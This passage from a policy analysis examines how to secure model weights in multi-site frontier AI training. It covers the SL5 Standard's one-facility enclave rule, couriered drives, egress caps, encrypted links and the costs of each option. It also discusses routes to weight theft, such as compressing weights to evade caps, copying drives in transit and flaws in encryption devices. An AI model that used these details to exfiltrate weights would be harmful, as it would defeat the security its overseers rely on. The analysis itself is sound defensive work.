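On day 60, an inspector finds that the landlord's cooling contractor changed its staff three weeks ago. Nobody vetted the new technicians, and several worked in the server hall without an escort. The logs show no sign of theft. The developer has four main options.

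| Response | Delay to the run | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep training and post two escorts around the clock | None | $0.2 million |
| Stop all four sites for three days and search the rented one | 3 days | $14.4 million |
| Disconnect the rented site for ten days, search it and readmit it | 2.5 days | $12 million |
| Disconnect it for the rest of the run | 13 days | $64 million |

The escorts cost little because two posts need only 1,920 hours of work over the remaining 40 days, at an assumed $100 an hour. They stop the problem from continuing but do nothing about any device a technician may already have planted.

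Disconnecting one of *n* equal sites for *d* days delays the run by about *d*/*n* days, as long as the remaining sites can restart quickly. With four sites, a ten-day search of one delays the run by about two and a half days, less than a three-day halt of all four. A developer that has practised disconnection can therefore search a site much more thoroughly for the same delay.

The last option costs $64 million if the developer must still pay the landlord. If the lease lets the developer stop paying, three sites working for 53 days cost the same as four working for 40, and the developer loses only time. The landlord would lose $1.2 million a day, so it might be more careful about who enters the hall.

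The choice between the escorts and the search depends on what the weights are worth. Suppose the chance of a hidden device raises the site's risk of theft from 2 percent to 10 percent a year, the figures used earlier for strong and weak sites. Over the remaining 40 days, this adds about 0.9 percentage points to the risk of theft. Spending $12 million to remove that added risk makes sense if losing the weights would cost the developer more than about $1.4 billion.

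Probably only some frontier models are worth that much. But the calculation counts only the developer's own loss. If a thief could use the model for cyberattacks or weapons research, other people would bear much of the damage. A developer that follows its own interests will therefore disconnect sites too rarely, which is a good argument for setting the rule in advance. For example, the baseline could require a search whenever unvetted people have been alone with the machines, regardless of the calculation's result.

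If a technician copied a checkpoint in the three weeks before the inspection, no option would undo that, and disconnecting the site would only keep the thief from getting later ones. The developer would also have to check the outgoing traffic records and the repair log, so both should be stored where the site's own staff cannot alter them.

### Should all the sites be identical?

Identical sites are easier to inspect because the developer can examine one design in depth and then check only whether the other sites match it. But any flaw in that design exists at every site.

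NIST discusses this trade-off in its catalogue, under a control that the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adopts. Using different technologies reduces the damage from a flaw in any one of them, but the added complexity can lead to mistakes and unauthorized settings. The Task Force applies the control only to the encryption devices between facilities.

I think the case for identical sites is stronger than it first looks when the threat is theft. Suppose flaws in an unreviewed design create a 2 percent yearly risk of theft, and the developer has capacity for four reviews, each of which finds half of the remaining flaws. If all the sites share one design, it gets all four reviews and the risk falls to 0.125 percent. If four sites have different designs, each design gets one review and each site keeps a 1 percent risk. A thief needs only one copy, so the total risk is almost 4 percent, about 30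 times higher.

Real reviews probably find less each time, and they may never find a backdoor that a manufacturer hid in a chip. Even if the reviews found nothing, one shared design would still give a thief fewer chances than four different ones.

Variety in site design is more useful for keeping the training run going. When researchers publish a serious flaw in a component that all four sites share, the developer has to repair every site. If each repair takes two days, the developer can stop all the sites for two days, or repair them one at a time over eight days while the unrepaired sites remain exposed. Either way, the run is delayed by two days. If each site has a different design, the flaw affects only one site and delays the run by half a day. But four designs are also likely to have about four times as many published flaws, so the average delay is similar. The main benefit of variety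 is that it avoids a failure of all the sites at once.

Against theft, variety helps most between successive defences at one site, as with the two encryption devices.

Developers have limited freedom in setting a baseline. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that few companies make the key AI hardware, which also gives buyers less leverage to get security features. A developer that rents halls gets the walls, doors and guards the landlord provides. It can still demand the same tests at every site and keep what it controls, such as machine settings and software, identical.

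### What the law requires, and who checks

The law asks developers to protect weights but mostly leaves the methods to them.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter set a security goal stating which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. This minimum is roughly comparable to RAND's SL3.

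For unreleased weights, the code lists measures including encryption, restricted physical access with regular inspections, and an internal register of the devices and locations that store the weights. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same goal. The register matters most for multi-site training because it has to include every training site. The code does not limit the number of sites or specify how to disconnect one.

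The European Commission's AI Office supervises these duties. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents and evaluate models, but the Act does not set up routine inspections of training sites, so in practice officials will learn about a site mainly from what the developer writes.

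California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no minimum level of security, so developers can make compliance easier by promising less. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but a theft of weights does not by itself count as one unless it leads to death or injury.

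A developer with a site in Illinois would also need to check that state's own measure, SB 315.

The EU and California duties fall on the developer, not its landlord. A landlord has to follow the baseline only if the lease requires it, and at present only the developer is likely to visit the building to check. Having an outside inspector visit every site on the register would add more than publishing another policy.

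### The objection about cost and delay

If a baseline keeps a powered hall empty for months while builders add shielding and investigators interview technicians, the developer loses the time it hoped to save by training across several sites. Rivals who accept weaker security would pull ahead. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* acknowledges that developers cannot add such features at short notice. Few halls now for rent are likely to meet the rules for classified facilities.

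Much of the cost looks small compared with the price of computing. The two-person rule needed about 34 employees at four sites. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost about $10 million a year, while the GPUs at the four sites in the example cost about $1.75 billion. The register, the separate keys and the practice disconnections mostly need engineers' time. Shielding a hall for tens of thousands of chips could cost far more, and the Task Force doesn't give a price for it.

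Delay is the stronger half of the objection. If a rule makes one of four sites join a run 30 days late, the run finishes about a week late. If the rule delays all four sites, the run finishes a month late. A developer can reduce the delay by starting vetting and inspections during construction and by admitting sites one at a time.

The Task Force replies that developers need not work at SL5 now, but it wants them to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They therefore have to start early on whatever takes longest, but can postpone the measures that slow down researchers. Guo and Tomlinson similarly argue that security is cheaper to build in at the start than to add later.

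This answers the objection better for new buildings than for existing ones. A lower baseline is more realistic for sites already in use. The proposed SL3 controls were meant to take six to 12 months to implement. A developer could require these controls at every site today and reserve the sites with better walls for its most dangerous models.

Rigid rules are also a concern, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for no longer committing to specific controls. A baseline can avoid some of this rigidity by specifying the required result and leaving the method open. For instance, it might require that no unvetted person can be alone with a server, and let each site choose between more guards, better locks and fewer visits. Sites have less flexibility over the building itself. A developer that signs a ten-year lease on an unshielded hall in 2026 has probably ruled out keeping SL5 weights there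 in 2029.

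## Could training continue if weights may not cross between sites by network?

Training inside one facility could continue, as could some of the work that follows pretraining. Ordinary pretraining across distant sites probably could not, because the sites have to exchange updates far more often than anyone could deliver them by hand. The rule against moving weights between sites by network comes from the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

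### The one-facility rule

The draft requires every system that works directly with protected weights to be inside a weight enclave, an isolated network within the developer's larger protected network. These systems include those used for training, running the model and studying its internals. Each enclave must stay in one physical facility. A developer may build enclaves at several facilities but may not connect them directly by network. Any transfer that exceeds an enclave's outbound limit must use encrypted physical media, such as drives, with "appropriate physical safeguards".

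The reason for barring network transfer is that hardware around each enclave caps outbound data, and a link wide enough for training would undermine that cap. Drives avoid this problem because someone has to carry them out of the building, which an intruder working through the network cannot do.

The drafters acknowledge that geographically distributed training "may prove infeasible under this constraint", or may need methods very different from today's.

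The rule applies only to "covered models", which the developer designates by setting capability thresholds. The larger protected network may still connect distant facilities, including offices in San Francisco, over encrypted links, so researchers need not live near the machines. Thiergart warned in 2025 that frontier engineers would refuse to move to the desert. The draft also seems to let an enclave span several buildings on one campus, since it requires hardened conduits for enclave traffic between buildings. It does not specify whether enclaves must be separated by rack, room or building.

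### How much can a courier carry?

One update in Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run is 144 terabytes. Assuming each drive holds 30 terabytes, the update would fit on five drives, which would fit in a briefcase. Delivering one update a day this way would match a steady connection of about 13 gigabits per second.

Copying need not take long either. A drive that writes 5 gigabytes per second, also an assumption, fills up in 100 minutes. Fifty drives writing 3 terabytes each at the same time would finish in 10 minutes.

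The obstacle is how often the sites have to exchange updates. Epoch AI's run needs 1.8 million synchronizations, but one exchange a day would allow only 100 in a 100-day run, so each site would have to train alone for 18,000 steps at a time.

Even a daily exchange is hard to arrange among 23 sites. On fibre, the sites pass pieces of the update around a ring, which would take couriers dozens of journeys, one after another. It would be quicker for 22 sites to send their drives to a central site, which would average the updates and send the result back. Epoch AI's sites stretch from Illinois to Philadelphia and Georgia. If the longest trip takes 12 hours by road, the round trip alone takes a full day. The sites would have to keep training while the drives travelled, then merge an update that was already a day old.

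*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which discusses how to prevent hidden training runs, suggests that limits which slow a gradient transfer to ten hours may be enough to dissuade a developer from training across separate groups of chips. The courier system is slower than that.

### Which training could live with a daily exchange?

Low-communication methods let sites train alone between exchanges, and one of them, DiLoCo, lost little quality with rounds of 500 steps. The next table shows how long 500 steps last in two 100-day runs, Epoch AI's and one with the 235,000 updates that DeepSeek-V3 needed.

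| | Epoch AI's run | Run with 235,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 4.8 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Steps between daily exchanges | 18,000 | 2,350 |
| Time for 500 steps | 40 minutes | 5 hours |

For Epoch AI's run, a daily exchange would be 36 times less frequent than one every 500 steps, and couriers could not keep up the 500-step rate unless the sites were very close together. For the smaller run, a daily exchange would be only about five times less frequent, and a van could cover the 80 km between Google's sites in Lincoln and the Omaha area several times a day. A developer with sites in one region might therefore pretrain a model by courier at the 500-step rate. But the experiments used models of 16 billion weights or fewer, and nobody knows whether letting sites train separately for 500 steps would be as harmless at frontier size.

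The drafters suggest that sites doing reinforcement learning might exchange gradients once a day on physical media, though they call the idea speculative. Each enclave would hold the whole model, generate and score its own attempts, and update its own copy for a day before the sites combined their changes.

The best evidence that training could continue is indirect. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, sites can generate attempts with weights that are two to five updates old. That suggests some tolerance for delay, but in those runs every site eventually received the same weights. In the drafters' version, the sites' models would drift apart for a day. No published experiment appears to have tried daily exchange, in reinforcement learning or in pretraining.

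A developer could avoid the drift by computing all the updates at one site and sending new weights to the others each day. To keep the writers within five updates of the latest version, the main site could make only about five updates a day, or 500 in 100 days. Each update could use very many attempts, but extra attempts probably bring diminishing returns, as extra text does in pretraining.

#### A small drive as an egress cap

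This arrangement has a security advantage because the two directions carry very different amounts of data. New weights need five large drives to enter the site. The attempts that come back are text, and at the rate estimated earlier for a site with 160,000 GPUs, they would total about 2.15 terabytes a day, which fits on one small drive.

The drive's capacity can then serve as an egress cap. If the guards let one drive of that size leave each day, and wipe or destroy the drives that brought the weights in, an intruder who filled every outgoing drive with weights would need 67 days to send out all 144 terabytes.

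The margin shrinks if the thief compresses the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, who found that a thief could probably compress a model to about one bit per weight and repair some of the damage with further training. At that size the copy would take up 9 terabytes and fit on about four days of outgoing drives. If the site also compressed its text to one bit per token, the daily drive would need to hold only about 134 gigabytes, and the theft would again take 67 days. The thief would also have to steal the drives on the road and get their keys.

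Some work needs almost no exchange between sites. Several sites can each train a different specialized version of a base model, or use it to generate synthetic training data, after a single delivery of its weights.

### Guarding the drives

Each drive in transit is another copy to protect. If 22 sites each send a drive to a central site and receive one back every day, that makes 44 shipments a day, or 4,400 over 100 days. A stolen drive that holds only a day's changes is of little use without the weights they apply to. But in reinforcement learning with a single updating site, every delivery contains the complete model.

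Encryption makes a stolen drive unreadable as long as the key stays safe. The key is small enough that it could be sent over an enclave's capped connection after the drive has arrived and someone has checked its seals. Staff would also notice a missing drive, but not a tapped fibre. A courier who copies a drive and returns it to its case is harder to detect, so the seals need to show whether the case has been opened.

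The draft does not say what safeguards are appropriate. If a developer applied the draft's two-person rule to every vehicle and each journey took 12 hours, the 44 shipments would require 1,056 hours of work a day, or about 185 full-time employees. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for escorts, wages for the whole run would be about $11 million, which is negligible next to the $150 billion that Epoch AI estimated for the servers. Finding so many trustworthy people would be harder than paying them. Couriers without the keys could be vetted less strictly, but they would still be obvious targets for bribery.

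Drives can also carry an attack into an enclave, as the USB device in the Stuxnet operation reportedly did. The equipment that reads a drive should therefore accept only a fixed quantity of numbers in a fixed format, and refuse anything that could run as a program. An attacker could still alter the numbers to damage the model. A digital signature from the sending enclave would reveal changes made in transit, but not changes made before signing.

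### Can long-distance links be made safe enough?

The drafters have not settled whether anyone can protect long-distance links against the strongest states, even with several approved encryption devices in a row. They ask for evidence on both sides and say that a negative answer would greatly constrain distributed training or rule it out.

#### The case for trusting the links

The draft's protected network already uses encrypted links to carry research, software and model outputs between distant facilities, passing the traffic through two devices from different suppliers. The NSA's programme for protecting classified information with commercial products uses the same arrangement, so protecting secret traffic on lines that an enemy might reach is an established practice.

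Drives also rely on encryption, and a state that can break the encryption on the fibre may be able to break it on a stolen drive too. The advantages of drives are therefore that people guard them and that they cannot leave a site unless someone carries them out.

Training traffic is also hard to record because there is so much of it. Each link in Epoch AI's run would carry 260 million terabytes in each direction, so a spy who wanted to save the encrypted stream and wait for a key to leak would need almost nine million 30-terabyte drives to store one direction. The spy would also need a copy of the weights to apply the gradients to. Low-communication training makes recording easier by reducing the traffic. With savings like those of Covenant-72B, the volunteer-run project described earlier, the stream would fit on about 4,000 drives.

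#### The case against

The draft describes an attacker with resources comparable to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge, a budget of up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades. Such an attacker does not need to break a cipher's mathematics. The draft lists firmware, hardware design, key management and protocol handling as places where one supplier's device might have a flaw.

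Using two suppliers helps only to the extent that their flaws are independent. In the earlier example, the chance that both devices had a usable flaw was 0.25 percent. If there is also a 1 percent chance that both contain the same compromised component, the total rises to about 1.2 percent, roughly five times as high. The drafters are unsure whether the approval level they specify for commercial devices is enough against this attacker, or whether developers need the NSA's stronger Type 1 equipment.

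Reliability is another problem. A safe encryption device "fails closed", blocking traffic when it breaks, and the draft lists backup arrangements for such devices as unresolved. If the 690,000 devices estimated earlier for Epoch AI's ring each lasted a million hours on average, one would fail about every 87 minutes. Engineers would need spare channels everywhere, and under pressure they might be tempted to bypass a broken device.

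Commercial practice is far below this standard. AWS's *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job* notes that distributed training usually transmits information directly related to the model, such as weights. Yet customers must opt in to encrypting the traffic between their machines.

The argument for allowing the links seems stronger if the threat is someone tapping the fibre than if it is an intruder inside a site, whom encryption would not stop. Even if the drafters' question were answered favourably, each enclave's connection would still have millions of times more bandwidth than its outbound limit allows. The drafters would have to let several enclaves share one boundary, with a single cap on everything that leaves the group. The security of the weights would then depend on every site inside that boundary.

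### What would the alternatives cost?

A developer that does not use couriers has three main choices. It can train at one large campus, pretrain there and do other work elsewhere, or accept encrypted links at a lower Security Level. Epoch AI's run, which uses 10 gigawatts for 100 days (1,000 gigawatt-days), provides a common measure for comparing them.

#### One large campus

A single campus fits the one-facility rule best, if its buildings count as one facility under the draft. The cap then works as designed, and no weights travel between sites during training.

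Keeping the weights at one site limits the power available for training. Among the campuses that Epoch AI lists, xAI plans 1.5 gigawatts in Memphis and Crusoe plans 1.8 gigawatts in Wyoming. On the same hardware, the full run would take 667 days at a 1.5-gigawatt campus and 556 days at a 1.8-gigawatt one. The smaller campus could instead do 15 percent of the computing in 100 days. That would still be about 15 times the computing used for Grok 4, which Epoch AI, writing in 2025, considered the largest training run so far. Using a single site would therefore limit how fast a developer could scale up training, but it would not have kept the developer from the frontier in 2025.

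Building a 10-gigawatt campus instead would take years. Even the strongest American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, and Epoch AI knew of no planned data centre with more than one gigawatt of its own off-grid generation. Grid connection requests for 200 megawatts or more took over 55 months, so one filed in late 2026 might not go through until mid-2031, after the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. The developer would also forgo spare capacity scattered across the existing American grid, which one study cited by Epoch AI put at 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their power use for 22 hours a year.

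An accident or sabotage at a single campus could stop the whole run. A state could also still steal the methods behind the model, which are too small for a cap on weights to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that guarding such insights against the strongest states could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Those measures would remove some of the freedom that the draft gives remote offices.

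#### Pretraining at one site, other work elsewhere

The delay shrinks if only part of the computing has to happen at the main campus. Suppose a fifth of the 1,000 gigawatt-days goes to pretraining and weight updates, and the rest to generating attempts and synthetic data. A 1.5-gigawatt campus would finish its share in 133 days, and other sites with 8.5 gigawatts would finish theirs in 94. If half the computing had to stay at the campus, it would need 333 days. These figures assume that the two kinds of work overlap perfectly, but they can't, because generating attempts requires a partly trained model. The other sites could spend the early months serving customers or generating data with an older model.

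The sites that write attempts still need copies of the weights, but they could be more secure than ordinary training sites because writing attempts is inference, which RAND's design for SL5 facilities covers. Such a site serves only the developer, so it can accept that design's limited connections and fixed software more easily than a chatbot service could. The main difficulty is practical work such as programming, where the model has to use tools and run code. Those tools change often, so they would have to run on machines outside the enclave.

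#### Encrypted links at a lower Security Level

If developers allow weights to cross between sites over encrypted links, they can use all the power available across those sites and train at nearly full speed. Epoch AI estimated that the delay would be at most five days over a 100-day run and that the network would cost less than 1 percent of construction.

The residual risk is highest because the developer gives up protection against the strongest states. RAND's proposed SL3 controls address 31 of the more feasible kinds of attack and are aimed at organized crime and insiders. They would still be an improvement for many developers. Thiergart estimated in 2025 that most were only moving from SL2 to SL3, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy think tank IAPS, warns that AI data centres are not on track to be secure against advanced states. If a developer at SL3 refused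 to link its sites, it would close one route to the weights, but a state would already have easier ones.

The next table compares these choices with couriers. Its most doubtful assumption is that a method for daily exchange exists. The lower courier figure comes from Rahman's formula, described earlier, and the higher one from the extra computing that published runs needed as they added sites.

| Choice | Power it can use | Time for the 1,000 gigawatt-day run | Main remaining risk |
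|---|---|---|---|
| One 1.5-gigawatt campus | 1.5 gigawatts | 667 days | Sabotage of the only site; theft of methods |
| Campus plus writing sites | 10 gigawatts, for some of the work | 133 to 333 days, or more | Copies at the writing sites |
| Enclaves joined by couriers | 10 gigawatts | Perhaps 127 to 180 days, untested | Thousands of shipments; a worse model |
| Encrypted links at SL3 | 10 gigawatts | Up to 105 days | A determined state |

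A developer could train ordinary models over encrypted links and confine its most dangerous ones to a single facility. This would be in the spirit of Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national programme that would protect AI systems from the vast majority of attackers and keep SL5 available in case it becomes strategically important.

The one-facility rule is harder to apply if a model crosses the threshold during training. Suppose four equal sites are training a model for 100 days, and tests on day 60 show that it now needs SL5 protection. Under the rule, the developer would have to erase the weights at three sites and finish at the fourth, where the remaining 40 days of work would take 160 days. The developer would also have to trust that nobody had copied the weights from any of the four sites in the first 60 days, when the protection was weaker. A developer that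 expects a model to cross the threshold should therefore start the run in one facility, even though the rule does not yet require it.
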